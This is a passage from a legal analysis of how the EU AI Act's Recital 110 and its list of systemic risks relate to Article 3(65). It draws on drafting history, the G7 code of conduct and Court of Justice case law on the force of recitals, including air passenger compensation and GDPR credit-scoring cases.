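The final round of negotiations between Parliament and Council, with the Commission taking part, began at 3 p.m. on 6 December. Agence Europe reported that the negotiators settled the rules on general-purpose AI within the first 22 hours. That would have left little time to discuss a list of examples in a recital. They had another opportunity in January, when Parliament and Council aligned the recitals with the articles they had agreed in December, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note of 26 January. The passage was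 Recital 60m in the resulting text.

The recital changes very little of the G7's wording. The December draft also listed "otherwise harmful content", which could have covered almost any lawful but objectionable text. That phrase was gone by the time the member states' ambassadors endorsed the Act on 2 February 2024. The endorsed version still used the G7's expression, "devote attention". This later became "pay attention", probably when the institutions' lawyer-linguists revised the text, and the change doesn't seem to affect the meaning.

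The definition changed more than the list did. In the December draft, a risk had to have a significant impact on the internal market because of its reach, "and with" actual or foreseeable negative effects on health, safety, rights or society. The final Article 3(65) replaces "and with" with "or due to", which makes the negative effects one possible cause of the market impact. The drafters had therefore written the list to accompany a definition that made harm a separate requirement. This helps to explain why a recital about market-wide risk lists so many harms and never mentions the market.

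The mismatch between Recital 111 and Article 51 over a model's reach probably has a similar origin. The negotiators had removed reach from the article as a separate ground for classification by 6 December, but it remains in the recital. The January alignment was evidently incomplete, so mismatches between the Act's recitals and articles are not always deliberate.

### An agenda for testing?

A provider could use the G7 code to argue that the recital's third sentence only lists things to test for. The G7 asked companies to "devote attention to the following risks as appropriate" when designing and carrying out tests, and did not define a legal category. A company that looked for self-replication and found none would have followed the code. On this reading, a provider should examine the eight concerns, but only Article 3(65) determines whether it has found a systemic risk.

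The G7's own use of "systemic risks" supports the argument. After the list, the code commits organisations to address "these risks, in particular systemic risks", which most naturally means that only some of the listed risks are systemic. Article 56(1) of the AI Act also supports the argument, because it requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it encourages codes of practice. This suggests that the legislature wanted international lists to guide the drafting of codes, without deciding in advance what a systemic risk is.

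However, the EU legislature adapted the words it borrowed. It took them out of a passage on testing, dropped "as appropriate", and put them in a paragraph that begins with the systemic risks that models could pose. The G7 had expressly accepted that jurisdictions might implement its actions in their own ways. It is also hard to argue that the borrowed words must remain as soft as the code they came from, because the legislature had considered a softer system. The negotiators chose binding duties even though France, Germany and Italy, as Agence Europe reported, had pressed for codes of conduct to replace the rules on general-purpose AI.

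The German version strengthens this reply a little. It says the listed risks must be taken into account ("Rechnung getragen werden muss"), which is firmer than the English "the need to pay attention". The French "prêter attention" is as mild as the English.

The reply refutes the claim that the list has nothing to do with the definition. The leaked heading, "Clarifying recital – systemic risk", makes that claim especially hard to defend as an account of the drafters' intent. But the reply does not show that every item is a systemic risk, because the legislature kept the G7's wording about paying attention to risks instead of using the firmer "include" of the first sentence. The testing argument is therefore persuasive about what sort of list this is, and it fits the items that name capabilities better than any other reading does, but it cannot justify ignoring the list when interpreting Article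 3(65).

### How much a court would make of this history

The Court of Justice accepts drafting history as an aid to interpretation, alongside a provision's wording, context and purpose. In *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (2013), a case about who may challenge EU acts in court, it consulted the preparatory documents of the failed EU constitution to decide the meaning of "regulatory act" in the treaties. It has been stricter about statements left out of the adopted text. In *Antonissen* (1991), a case about how long job-seekers may stay in another member state, it refused to rely on a declaration in the Council's minutes because the legislation did not refer to the declaration's content.

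The leaked draft would probably carry little weight under that approach, because nobody reading the published Act in 2024 could have learned of the draft's heading from the text. The G7 code would carry more weight because it is public and Recital 110 refers to "international approaches".

The code is also not binding, and Habuka and Socol de la Osa classify it as "soft law". That would not prevent the Court from consulting it. In *N Luxembourg 1* (2019), a dispute over Danish tax on interest payments, the Court interpreted the term "beneficial owner" in an EU directive. It held that the OECD's model tax convention and its commentaries were relevant, although neither binds the EU, because the Commission's proposal showed that the directive drew on the model and pursued the same aim.

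The tax case is a useful but incomplete parallel to Recital 110. In that case an official proposal identified the source, whereas the AI Act's legislature named none, so a party would have to prove the link by comparing the texts, which are similar enough to do so. Whether they share an aim is more open to dispute, since the G7 was giving voluntary guidance and the EU was explaining a law with fines. A court could readily use the G7 code to interpret "design acquisition" or the disinformation item, but it would have less reason to let the code's voluntary character determine what Article 3(65) covers.

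Another difference is that the borrowed tax term was in a binding article, while the wording from Hiroshima and Bletchley is in a recital. Even an exact account of its origin therefore could not give that wording more legal force than the Court allows recitals in general.

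## What a recital can and cannot do in EU law

Under the Court of Justice's case law, a lawyer may use a recital to interpret an article, but not to depart from it or to make up for a missing one. The Court has maintained this rule for more than thirty years, but it is hard to apply because interpreting an article can be difficult to distinguish from adding to it. In a famous ruling on delayed flights, for example, the Court gave passengers a right that many lawyers could not find in the articles.

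### The judgments behind the rule

The early cases were mostly about farming. *Casa Fleischhandels-GmbH v Bundesanstalt für landwirtschaftliche Marktordnung* (1989), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Communities (as it was then called), concerned a German meat company that had received EU aid for storing beef. A general regulation allowed the aid only for meat stored within six days of slaughter. Three later regulations, each for a temporary aid programme, extended the limit to ten days. The articles of a fourth did not, but a recital in its German version stated that it was appropriate to adapt the conditions, including the time between slaughter and storage.

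The Court applied the six-day limit. It held in paragraph 31 that a recital "may cast light on the interpretation" of a legal rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". The stray recital described a change that the articles did not make. It was probably left over from copying, because it had the same wording as recitals in the three earlier regulations and was missing from every other language version.

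Nine years later, in *Nilsson & Ors* (1998), the Court gave the rule its best-known wording. Swedish prosecutors had charged three people over the insemination of four cows with semen from Belgian Blue bulls, a breed whose gene for extreme muscle growth often makes calving difficult. An EU directive barred member states from blocking the semen of pure-bred bulls that another member state had accepted after prescribed tests, as Belgium had done here. But according to the directive's fourth recital, "any impairment of the pedigree must be avoided" and breeding bulls had to be free from hereditary defects. The Swedish court asked whether the recital allowed Sweden to make an exception.

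The Court answered no, holding in paragraph 54 that a preamble has "no binding legal force" and cannot be used to justify departing from the act's own provisions. It added that the recital and the directive did not conflict anyway, since the tests were the directive's own method of keeping hereditary defects out of the herd. The recital explained why the tests existed but gave Sweden no separate power to address the same concern.

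*Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005) shows how the ban also limits interpretation. A German company exported cheese to Yugoslavia in 1990 and received an export refund, a payment that covers the gap between EU and world prices. Five years later the customs office demanded the money back because the cheese was meant for processing. The national court cited a recital under which the refund "is calculated for products intended for direct consumption".

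The Court held that the cheese could still qualify if it fitted one of the product codes in the regulation's annex. In paragraph 32, it ruled out using a preamble for "interpreting those provisions in a manner clearly contrary to their wording", citing *Nilsson* and another 1998 judgment, *Manfredi*. The word "clearly" limits this rule to readings that the wording plainly excludes, so a recital can still influence the choice between readings that the wording allows.

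In *IATA and ELFAA* (2006), two airline associations challenged Regulation 261/2004, the EU law on passengers' rights when airlines deny boarding or when flights are cancelled or late. Recitals 14 and 15 gave the impression that "extraordinary circumstances", such as dangerous weather, excused airlines from all their obligations. Under the articles, such circumstances excused airlines only from paying compensation for cancelled flights. The associations argued that this mismatch made the law too uncertain to be valid. In paragraph 76, the Court accepted that the recitals created some ambiguity, but found the articles perfectly clear and upheld them.

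*Puppinck* (2019) came from a citizens' initiative, a petition with at least a million signatures that asks the Commission to propose a law. The organisers of the initiative, "One of us", wanted to end EU funding for activities that destroy human embryos, but the Commission declined to propose a law. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment in Case C-418/18 P Puppinck and Others v Commission* (2019), the Grand Chamber, which hears the Court's most important cases, dismissed their appeal. Vogiatzis (2020), in *The Commission's 'Communication' on a Successful European Citizens' Initiative before the Court*, observes that the Grand Chamber largely agreed with the General Court and with the Advocate General, a member of the Court who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide.

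One of the organisers' complaints was that the Commission had not set out its legal and political conclusions "separately", as recital 20 of the regulation on citizens' initiatives says it "should". The matching article requires both conclusions but omits "separately". The Court repeated the formula from *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* in paragraph 76 and refused to treat separation as binding. Of these five cases, this is the closest to an attempt to enforce Recital 110 directly, because the organisers asked the Court to turn a "should" in the preamble into a duty.

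The Court took the same approach in a data protection case, *FT v DW* (2023). A dental patient wanted a free copy of his records to prepare a claim against the dentist. Recital 63 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) describes the right of access as a way for people to check that the processing of their data is lawful. The Court held that the patient did not need to have that aim, because the article that grants the right contains no such condition.

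### Four uses of a recital

These judgments allow some uses of a recital and forbid others. Suppose, for example, that before a national election a political group uses a general-purpose AI model to run thousands of fake accounts that hold convincing conversations with voters. Recital 110 lists negative effects on "democratic processes" as an example of systemic risk. The binding definition in Article 3(65) refers to negative effects on "society as a whole" and doesn't mention elections.

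The AI Office could use the recital to clarify the vague phrase "society as a whole". The phrase can easily be read to include the integrity of elections, and the recital is good evidence that the legislature intended that meaning. The Court readily accepts this use of recitals. In 2024, in *Jemerak*, it had to decide whether a German notary who authenticates the sale of a Russian company's flat provides "legal advisory services", which EU sanctions prohibit. An opinion piece in *The Week Nº21* recounts that the Advocate General stressed that the only elements of a definition were in a recital. She concluded that the notary's work fell outside the ban, and the Court agreed.

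A recital can even clarify a term that determines the maximum fine a company faces. The GDPR sets the maximum fine for an "undertaking" as a percentage of its turnover. Under recital 150, "undertaking" should be understood as in competition law, where it can mean a whole corporate group. In *ILVA* (2025), the Court read the article that way, so the maximum depends on the group's turnover and not only on that of the company that broke the rules. The second sentence of Recital 110 also uses the words "should be understood". The parallel is imperfect, since recital 150 of the GDPR refers to a legal concept with decades of case law, whereas Recital 110 mostly gives examples.

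Recitals can also show a law's purpose. If a provider argued that the AI Act is a market law, so Article 55 concerns only commercial harm, the AI Office could cite Recital 110 to show that the legislature evidently had elections in mind too. It should also cite Article 1, which names democracy among the things the Act is meant to protect, because a purpose that appears in both an article and a recital is much harder to dismiss.

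The Court would not accept an argument that contradicts a clear provision. Suppose the group had run its fake accounts on a small, older model. The first sentence of Recital 110 covers harm to elections without mentioning high-impact capabilities, but the AI Office could not argue from this that the model's modest abilities are irrelevant. Article 3(65) plainly requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Dropping that condition would mean derogating from the article, as Sweden tried to do in *Nilsson*.

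A recital also cannot add a duty or right that no article contains. Recital 110 mentions the dissemination of false content, but the AI Office could not infer from it that every provider must remove false political claims made with its model. If the Office wanted a provider to restrict fake accounts, it would have to argue from Article 55 and could use the recital only to support part of that argument.

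The line between clarifying a term and adding to the law is the least stable of these boundaries. If "society as a whole" covers elections, a provider has to assess a risk it might otherwise have ignored, so from its point of view the recital has created new work. Legally, though, Article 55 already imposed the duty, and the recital only helped to determine its scope. How convincing this distinction is depends on how naturally the article's wording supports the proposed meaning.

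Lawyers also disagree about when they may turn to the recitals. According to the explanatory notes to the UK's *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018*, the reader starts with the words of the provision, usually stops there if they are clear, and looks for the purpose in the recitals if they are ambiguous. On that account, a provider could keep Recital 110 out of an argument by showing that Article 3(65) is clear.

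Petrić (2023), in *The Court of Justice of the E.U*, examined 135 questions of interpretation that national courts had sent to the Court between mid-2018 and 2020. The Court cited the wording of the provision in 57% of its answers and the purpose in 66%. It usually found the purpose in an article or the preamble of the law itself. The figures count purposes from both places together, so they do not show how often a recital decided the outcome. But they make it unlikely that the Court looks at purpose only after the wording has failed to settle the question. Petrić also found that the Court often calls a text "clear" only after comparing it with the provisions around it.

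This dispute matters little for Recital 110, because hardly anyone could call Article 3(65) clear, especially the word "specific". Still, the article does require a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and no recital can remove that condition.

### Why legislators put rules in the preamble anyway

Recitals would cause fewer disputes if legislators followed their own drafting rules. Parliament, the Council and the Commission agreed on 22 drafting guidelines in 1998, and their legal services turned them into a manual, the Joint Practical Guide, in 2003. Under guideline 10, recitals give concise reasons for the main provisions without repeating or paraphrasing them. They must not contain "normative provisions or political exhortations". A normative provision imposes a duty or gives someone a right.

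Drafters often break this rule. In his lecture *Is Legislative Drafting an Art or a Science?* (2005), Jean-Claude Piris, then head of the Council's Legal Service, quoted a report for the British Foreign Office, which found that lawmakers often put material other than reasons into recitals, so that these become "almost a third kind of law-making".

Piris mainly wanted to explain why EU laws are unclear, but his explanation also fits the misuse of recitals. EU law is "negotiated law", and some of its negotiators are diplomats, who may treat a text as a record of a deal that everyone in the room understands, when they should be writing instructions for people who were not there. Piris recalled complaints in negotiations that a draft was too clear, because clarity would have made agreement impossible.

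For negotiators in that position, the preamble is a convenient place to put a failed demand. The side that wanted a binding rule gets a recital, and its opponents can point out that the recital binds nobody. This leaves the matter unsettled, and both sides may cite the text later.

The EU's 2004 directive on compensation for crime victims is a good example. The Commission had proposed minimum standards for all victims of violent crime, but the member states could not reach the required unanimity. They removed the standards from the articles and kept rules for victims of crimes committed abroad and a short provision on national compensation schemes. Several recitals still included the wider aim of protecting all victims, while others concerned cross-border cases.

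These recitals were of little help when an Italian court asked whether the directive also protected people attacked in their own country. The case concerned a victim of sexual violence in Italy whose attackers had fled, and Agence Europe covered it in *According to Court, Member States must grant compensation to any victim*. As Petrić recounts, Advocate General Michal Bobek complained that "the game of 'choose the recital you like' leads wherever one wishes". The Court ruled in 2020 that national compensation schemes must cover residents too. It relied heavily on the wording of the article, which refers generally to victims of crimes committed in a state's territory, whereas other articles expressly require a cross-border element.

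In a more familiar example, Parliament wanted the GDPR's article on automated decisions to entitle people to an explanation of decisions about them. The final article left this out, but recital 71 still refers to a right "to obtain an explanation", and lawyers argued for years over whether the right existed. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about an automated credit check, the Court found a right to an explanation in a different article, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Parliament's side got much of what it wanted, but only because the Court could base the right on binding text.

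Recital 110 does not quite fit the misuse that Piris described. Its drafting history gives no sign that anyone first tried to put the eight concerns into an article, and the leaked draft already called the passage a "clarifying recital". It still fits guideline 10 badly, because it gives hardly any reasons for Article 3(65) and instead describes what "systemic risk" covers. Recital 111 is closer to that misuse, because it contains a leftover reference to a model's reach as a separate ground for classification.

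### What scholars have made of the case law

Klimas and Vaiciukaite (2008), in *The Law of Recitals In European Community Legislation*, derived a more exact set of rules from the Court's decisions. In their account, a recital has no independent legal value, but it can widen the scope of an ambiguous provision. It cannot narrow the scope of an unambiguous provision, although it can help to establish what kind of provision the legislature wrote, which may narrow the scope indirectly.

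The first part of this thesis matters for the AI Act because it accepts that a recital can extend the law in practice. If the word "specific" is ambiguous, Recital 110 may support the broader meaning, which would give providers more risks to assess. On this view, anyone who objects to a reading that widens a provision's scope has to argue that the words were never ambiguous or that the proposed meaning does not fit them, because the wider scope alone is not a valid objection.

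The claim about unambiguous provisions agrees with *Deutsches Milch-Kontor*, where the Court refused to use a recital to exclude cheese from the refund scheme. *Confédération paysanne* (2018) is harder to reconcile with the claim. The EU's directive on genetically modified organisms exempts those produced by mutagenesis, which changes an organism's own genes without inserting foreign DNA. The exemption contains no condition about how old the technique is, but according to recital 17, the directive should not apply to techniques that people have conventionally used and that "have a long safety record".

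The Court limited the exemption to those older techniques, so plants made with newer gene-editing methods came under the directive's controls. It also relied on the principle that exceptions should be narrow, and on the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against a serious risk before the science is certain. Those are respectable reasons, but a grower who read only the articles and annexes would not have found the condition about a safety record.

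One can defend the result by calling "mutagenesis" ambiguous, since the legislature wrote the exemption in 2001, before the newer methods existed. But by that reasoning, new technology would make almost any general term ambiguous, which would give recitals a great deal of influence over laws on technology, including the AI Act.

Petrić describes the purposes stated in preambles as "authoritative" though not legally binding, and notes that in some cases recitals seem to do more than guide interpretation. That is a fair description of *Confédération paysanne*, but it is less useful for predicting the Court's future rulings because it leaves open how much authority a given recital has.

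### Sturgeon: compensation for delayed passengers

The hardest case for the official rule is *Sturgeon* (2009), which arose from the same air passenger regulation as *IATA and ELFAA*. A family flying with Condor reached Frankfurt about 25 hours late, and two Air France passengers reached Vienna 22 hours late. They all claimed the fixed compensation that the regulation gives for cancelled flights, which ranges from EUR 250 to EUR 600 depending mainly on distance.

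The articles seemed to be against the passengers. Article 5 gives compensation for cancellation, with exceptions. Article 6, on delay, entitles passengers to help such as meals and a hotel room, and to a refund if the delay lasts at least five hours and they decide not to travel, but it does not mention compensation. The Court accepted that a delayed flight is not a cancelled one, however long the delay, so the passengers could not win just by arguing that a long delay was a "cancellation".

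The Court then turned to the preamble. In paragraph 42, which Petrić quotes alongside the stricter formula from *Nilsson*, it described an act's operative part as "indissociably linked to the statement of reasons for it". In the next paragraph it considered recital 15, which mentions long delays in connection with extraordinary circumstances. In the articles, those circumstances excuse an airline only from paying compensation. The Court reasoned that mentioning the excuse for long delays would be pointless unless airlines otherwise had to pay compensation for them, so the legislature must have linked long delays to compensation.

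This inference is weak. In *IATA and ELFAA*, the Court had refused to let airlines use the same recital to escape an obligation. It found that the recital made the defence of extraordinary circumstances look broader than it was under the articles. The natural explanation was loose drafting. Three years later, the Court treated the loose wording as evidence that passengers had a right the articles did not mention.

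The Court's argument from equal treatment is much better. EU legislation must treat comparable situations alike unless there is an objective reason for a difference, and judges should interpret it that way where they can. The Court saw the compensation as making up for lost time, and a passenger who arrives a day late loses the same amount of time whether the flight was delayed or cancelled.

The Court based the threshold for delays on the regulation's rules for cancellations. An airline that cancels a flight at the last minute can avoid paying compensation by offering another flight that leaves no more than one hour early and arrives less than two hours late. A passenger whose replacement flight falls outside those limits can therefore receive compensation after losing about three hours. The Court concluded that delayed passengers should receive it too if they reach their final destination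 three hours or more after the scheduled time. As with cancellations, airlines could still avoid paying by proving extraordinary circumstances.

Critics, above all the airlines, replied that the judges were legislating. Article 6 lists in detail what delayed passengers should receive, and compensation is not on the list. The obvious conclusion is that the legislature left it out on purpose. Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston had also seen a problem of equal treatment in the regulation, but she thought that solving it by choosing a number of hours was a job for the legislature, not the Court. She suggested hearing further argument on whether the regulation was valid.

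The main question is whether Article 6 leaves compensation open or deliberately excludes it. In a 2019 ruling that Petrić quotes, the Court explained that where the wording "is open to more than one interpretation", it prefers the reading that is compatible with higher law. If Article 6 says nothing about compensation, its wording allows a right that follows from equal treatment. If its list is complete, there is only one reading, and the Court should have struck the rule down or left it alone.

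The legislature more likely meant the list to be complete, because it carefully distinguished between cancellation and delay. But the Court had a practical reason to avoid that conclusion, since declaring part of the regulation invalid would have disrupted a system that protected millions of passengers.

The airlines were able to argue the point again in *Nelson* (2012). A German court referred a case about a Lufthansa flight from Lagos that had arrived more than 24 hours late. An English court referred another, in which TUI Travel, British Airways, easyJet and IATA had asked Britain's aviation regulator to confirm that it would not make airlines pay compensation for delays. They argued that *Sturgeon* was incompatible with legal certainty, the Montreal Convention on international air travel, and the Court's own decision in *IATA and ELFAA*.

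The Grand Chamber rejected these arguments and confirmed the right to compensation after a delay of three hours. It relied chiefly on equal treatment, which suggests that the inference from recital 15 had never been essential. It also refused to limit the ruling to future flights, so airlines had to pay for past delays as well. The regulation's articles still did not mention this right. The following year, the Commission sensibly proposed to add it, though with a threshold longer than three hours.

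### How firm is the ban?

*Sturgeon* and *Nelson* do not make recitals binding. In both cases passengers relied on an existing right to compensation in Article 7 of the regulation, and the Court extended it to a new group of people on the basis of equal treatment, a principle that ranks above ordinary legislation. Without that principle, recital 15 would probably have helped the passengers as little as it had helped the airlines. In *Confédération paysanne*, the Court similarly combined a recital with the precautionary principle and a general term in the directive. The litigants in *Casa*, *Nilsson* and *Puppinck* had only a recital to rely on, and they lost.

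The ban is therefore firm when the recital is the only support for a reading, but much weaker when other strong arguments favour the same reading. The Court's usual formula is a poor guide to the cases in between because it does not mention those other arguments. A lawyer who wants to predict the result should ask what else supports the proposed reading and whether any words in the article could be read that way.

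Providers of AI models therefore cannot dismiss Recital 110 just by quoting *Nilsson*. Article 3(65) has several vague terms, such as "specific" and "society as a whole", and the AI Office could use the recital together with the protection of fundamental rights to argue for reading them broadly. The Court could accept such a reading without departing from its case law.

The Court would find it much harder to repeat *Sturgeon* by extending Article 55 to models outside the regulated class, because the legislature drew that line expressly in Article 51 and let the Commission designate further models. One could argue that two models that pose the same danger to an election should be subject to the same duties, even if only one has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can deal with such unequal treatment through its designation power, so the Court has little reason to do so through a recital.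 The Court had no comparable way to help delayed passengers in 2009. Fines also need a clear legal basis, which is a further reason for caution.

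## How the Court of Justice treats lists of examples in recitals

The air passenger regulation behind *Sturgeon* also contains the closest precedent for the list in Recital 110. Article 5(3) gives airlines a defence of "extraordinary circumstances", but only if they could not have avoided the cancellation by taking all reasonable measures. The 2004 regulation does not define "extraordinary circumstances" and only gives examples in recital 14, under which they "may, in particular, occur" in cases of political instability, bad weather, security risks, "unexpected flight safety shortcomings" and strikes.

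Airlines and passengers have argued about these examples ever since, because a lot of money depends on them. For an aircraft with 180 passengers, even the lowest rate of EUR 250 each comes to EUR 45,000. The resulting judgments show how much it matters whether an event is on such a list.

### Technical faults: listed, but usually no excuse

On 28 June 2005, Friederike Wallentin-Hermann was due to fly from Vienna to Brindisi via Rome with her husband and daughter. Five minutes before departure, they learned that Alitalia had cancelled the first flight because of a complex engine defect found in a check the day before. They missed their connection and reached Brindisi three hours and forty minutes late. She claimed EUR 250, plus EUR 10 for telephone calls, and Alitalia refused to pay.

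In *Friederike Wallentin-Hermann v Alitalia* (2008), the Court of Justice accepted that a technical problem, such as an engine defect, may be one of the listed "unexpected flight safety shortcomings". In paragraph 22, it called the list "only indicative" and held that the listed events are not extraordinary circumstances in themselves but "may produce such circumstances".

Under the Court's own test, set out in the next paragraph, an event counts only if it is not inherent in the normal exercise of the airline's activity and its nature or origin puts it beyond the airline's actual control. Airlines constantly deal with technical problems and inspect their aircraft to find them, so a fault that comes to light during maintenance, or because the airline neglected maintenance, does not in itself qualify. The Court gave hidden manufacturing defects, sabotage and terrorism as causes that could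 qualify, and left the Austrian court to apply the test to Alitalia's engine.

The legislature had listed safety shortcomings as a possible excuse for an airline. After the judgment announced in the Court's press release *An air carrier may not as a general rule refuse to pay* (2008), the most common kind of safety shortcoming usually did not excuse the airline.

The Court did not explain exactly how it arrived at the test. It referred to the usual meaning of the words, their context and the purpose of the regulation, and it described qualifying events as "like those listed in recital 14". This suggests that it worked out the meaning of "extraordinary" from what storms, political unrest and security risks have in common. It then applied that meaning to the examples themselves and found one of them too broad. The reasoning looks circular but is sensible enough, since a list can show what kind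 of event the legislature had in mind even if one of its headings covers too much.

The Court had a further reason to be strict, because Article 5(3) is an exception to a right that protects consumers and the Court interprets such exceptions narrowly.

### Birds, debris and other unlisted events

The Court accepted a collision with a bird as an extraordinary circumstance in *Pešková* (2017), and damage to a tyre from loose debris on a runway in *Germanwings* (2019), although recital 14 does not mention birds or objects on runways. According to a note on *Germanwings* in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, the Court read Article 5(3) "in the light of recital 14". The recital therefore helped to explain the exception without limiting it to the listed events.

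In *van der Lans* (2015), by contrast, the Court refused to excuse an airline whose aircraft had broken down because some components failed prematurely. A damaged tyre and a failed component could both be called safety shortcomings, but they differ in where the damage came from, as Advocate General Pikamäe (2021) explained in his survey of these cases in *Airhelp Ltd v Scandinavian Airlines System SAS*. Parts wear out as a normal result of flying aircraft, but debris comes from outside the airline's operations.

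The Court later added petrol on a runway and a collision in which another airline's aircraft hit a parked one. Such events do not have to be rare. In *Airhelp Ltd v Scandinavian Airlines System Denmark* (2021), the Court described them as "more or less frequent in practice", so the legal meaning of "extraordinary" now differs somewhat from its everyday meaning.

A qualifying event excuses the airline only if it caused the disruption. The General Court, which now answers many of the questions that national courts ask about passenger compensation, applied this condition in March 2026. According to Agence Europe's *Air passenger compensation*, a general failure of the security control at Cologne-Bonn airport had delayed passengers on an earlier flight. European Air Charter made that flight wait for them and used a replacement aircraft for its later flight from Düsseldorf to Varna. The later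 flight was more than three hours late. The airline could not rely on the security failure against passengers on the later flight, because their delay resulted from its own decision.

### Strikes: an example the Court narrowed

Strikes are the best test of how much weight a listed example carries, because recital 14 names "strikes that affect the operation of an operating air carrier". It makes no exception for strikes by the airline's own staff.

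The first major case began on 30 September 2016, when the management of the German airline TUIfly surprised its staff with a restructuring plan. Between 1 and 10 October, absence through sickness reached 89% among cockpit crew and 62% among cabin crew, according to Agence Europe's *A wildcat strike by staff does not justify an airline company refusing*. The absences were a "wildcat" strike, meaning one that no trade union had called. TUIfly cancelled or delayed many flights and refused to compensate the passengers.

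The passengers won in *Krüsemann* (2018), where the Court departed from Advocate General Tanchev's opinion, as the consumer law blog post *Joined cases Krüsemann* (2018) noted. The Court held that the mention of strikes in a recital does not make a strike "necessarily and automatically" a ground for exemption (quoted in The Irish Times' *Airlines must compensate passengers for wildcat strikes, EU court rules*). The Court reasoned that restructuring and the conflicts it causes are a normal part of running a company. The strike was also not beyond TUIfly's control, since an agreement with the staff had ended it.

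Because these facts were unusual, airlines could argue that an official union strike was different. Scandinavian Airlines (SAS) did so after its pilots in Denmark, Norway and Sweden went on strike for seven days in 2019, mainly over pay and working hours. SAS cancelled more than 4,000 flights, affecting about 380,000 passengers. One of them, booked from Malmö to Stockholm, transferred his claim for EUR 250 to Airhelp, a company that pursues such claims. SAS calculated that compensating everyone would cost about EUR 117 million.

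Pikamäe agreed with SAS that the strike was extraordinary. He considered the recital's reference to strikes "particularly relevant", although he accepted that it did not automatically cover every strike. He argued mainly that a trade union is independent of the employer, so a strike it calls comes from outside the airline. Under this approach, SAS would still have had to prove that it had taken all reasonable measures to avoid the cancellations.

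The Grand Chamber disagreed a week later in *Airhelp*. It treated strikes as a normal part of collective bargaining and therefore of any employer's activity. Workers have a fundamental right to strike, so an employer can foresee that they may use it, especially when a union gives notice. SAS had also known since the summer of 2018 that the unions had terminated the existing pay agreement. It could prepare for a strike and negotiate, so it kept some control over events.

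In paragraph 42, the Court concluded that the legislature's reference to strikes in recital 14 means strikes "external to the activity of the air carrier", such as those by air traffic controllers or airport staff. A strike by the airline's own employees can qualify only if they make demands that "only the public authorities can satisfy", such as a change to state pensions.

This is not a very convincing account of what the legislature meant in 2004. A pilots' strike is the most obvious example of a strike that affects an airline's operation, and nothing in the recital excludes it. The Court's result is easier to defend as an interpretation of Article 5(3), given the two-part test and the narrow reading of exceptions. Lawyers usually describe recitals as aids to interpreting articles, but here the Court first decided what the article meant and then adjusted the meaning of the recital to match.

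### The 2026 reform puts a list in the binding text

The EU legislature has now replaced this arrangement. *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) adds a definition of extraordinary circumstances to Article 2 of the air passenger regulation, using the Court's two-part test almost word for word. It also adds an annex of events that "shall be considered as extraordinary". Parliament approved the text by 646 votes to 12, according to its *Air passenger rights* (2026), which describes the list as strictly following the Court's case law.

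The new list is longer and more exact than the one in recital 14. The table compares the recital's five examples, and some events it did not mention, with the closest entries in the annex.

| Recital 14 (2004) | Closest entries in the annex (2026) |
|---|---|
| Political instability | War or insurrection |
| Bad weather | Weather, or damage from it, that is incompatible with safe operation of the flight |
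| Security risks | Sabotage, terrorism and, if beyond the airline's control, risks or damage from other unlawful acts |
| Unexpected flight safety shortcomings | Hidden manufacturing or design defects that the manufacturer or an authority reveals |
| Strikes that affect the airline | Strikes at airports, air navigation services and some ground handlers; strikes at the airline only over demands that public authorities alone can satisfy |
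| Not mentioned | Damage from animals or foreign objects; contaminated runways |

The changes to safety shortcomings and strikes closely follow *Wallentin-Hermann* and *Airhelp*. Many entries also include part of the test, such as the condition that a strike be beyond the airline's control. An airline must meet every element of an entry and also prove that the event directly caused the disruption and that reasonable measures would not have prevented it.

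The new Article 6c introduces the list with the words "include, but are not limited to", as does the first sentence of Recital 110, but the legal effect is very different. An airline that relies on a listed event will only have to show that the event matches the entry, while one that relies on an unlisted event must explain why it meets the general definition. The AI Office cannot rely on Recital 110 in the same way, because no article of the AI Act provides that the listed risks "shall be considered" systemic.

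Under Article 6(2) of the AI Act, AI systems listed in Annex III "shall be considered to be high-risk", subject to the exceptions in Article 6(3). The legislature could have given its examples of systemic risk a similar effect, but it left them in the preamble. This is good evidence that it did not intend a listing to settle whether a risk is systemic.

The reform became Regulation (EU) 2026/2202 and entered into force on 22 October 2026, but most of its rules apply only from 23 October 2027, according to SkyRefund's *What the EU's 2026 Passenger Rights Reform Means for You* (2026), a guide from a company that handles compensation claims. Until then, courts must keep using recital 14 and the existing judgments in disputes between passengers and airlines.

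### Credit scores and recital 71 of the GDPR

The Court has given more weight to examples in recitals in data protection law. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71 gives two examples, the "automatic refusal of an online credit application" and online recruitment without human intervention.

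In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a German bank refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay debts. When the woman asked how it had calculated her score, SCHUFA gave her the score and a general explanation but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it made no decision about her, because it only supplied information and the bank decided whether to lend.

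The recital's example, the refusal of credit, did not quite fit these facts. The bank had refused the credit, but the dispute was about a score that another company had calculated earlier. The Court still used the example as evidence that the legislature meant "decision" to be a broad term. It then held that calculating the score can itself be a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

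The Court's other main reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the customer could demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would have had no duty to provide that information. This gap probably mattered more than the recital, but both arguments supported the same reading, and the word "decision" was broad enough to allow it.

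The Court also took more detailed requirements from recital 71. Article 22 lets member states authorise automated decisions if their laws contain "suitable measures" to protect people. In the light of the recital, the Court held that these measures must include appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and steps to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. Article 22 mentions none of these, but the Court treated them as part of what "suitable" means. This is a much more ambitious use of a recital than anything in the airline cases.

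Recital 71 of the GDPR also lists a right to an explanation, which Parliament tried and failed to include in Article 22. Article 22(3) lists only the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing EUR 10 a month because an automated check rated her creditworthiness too low.

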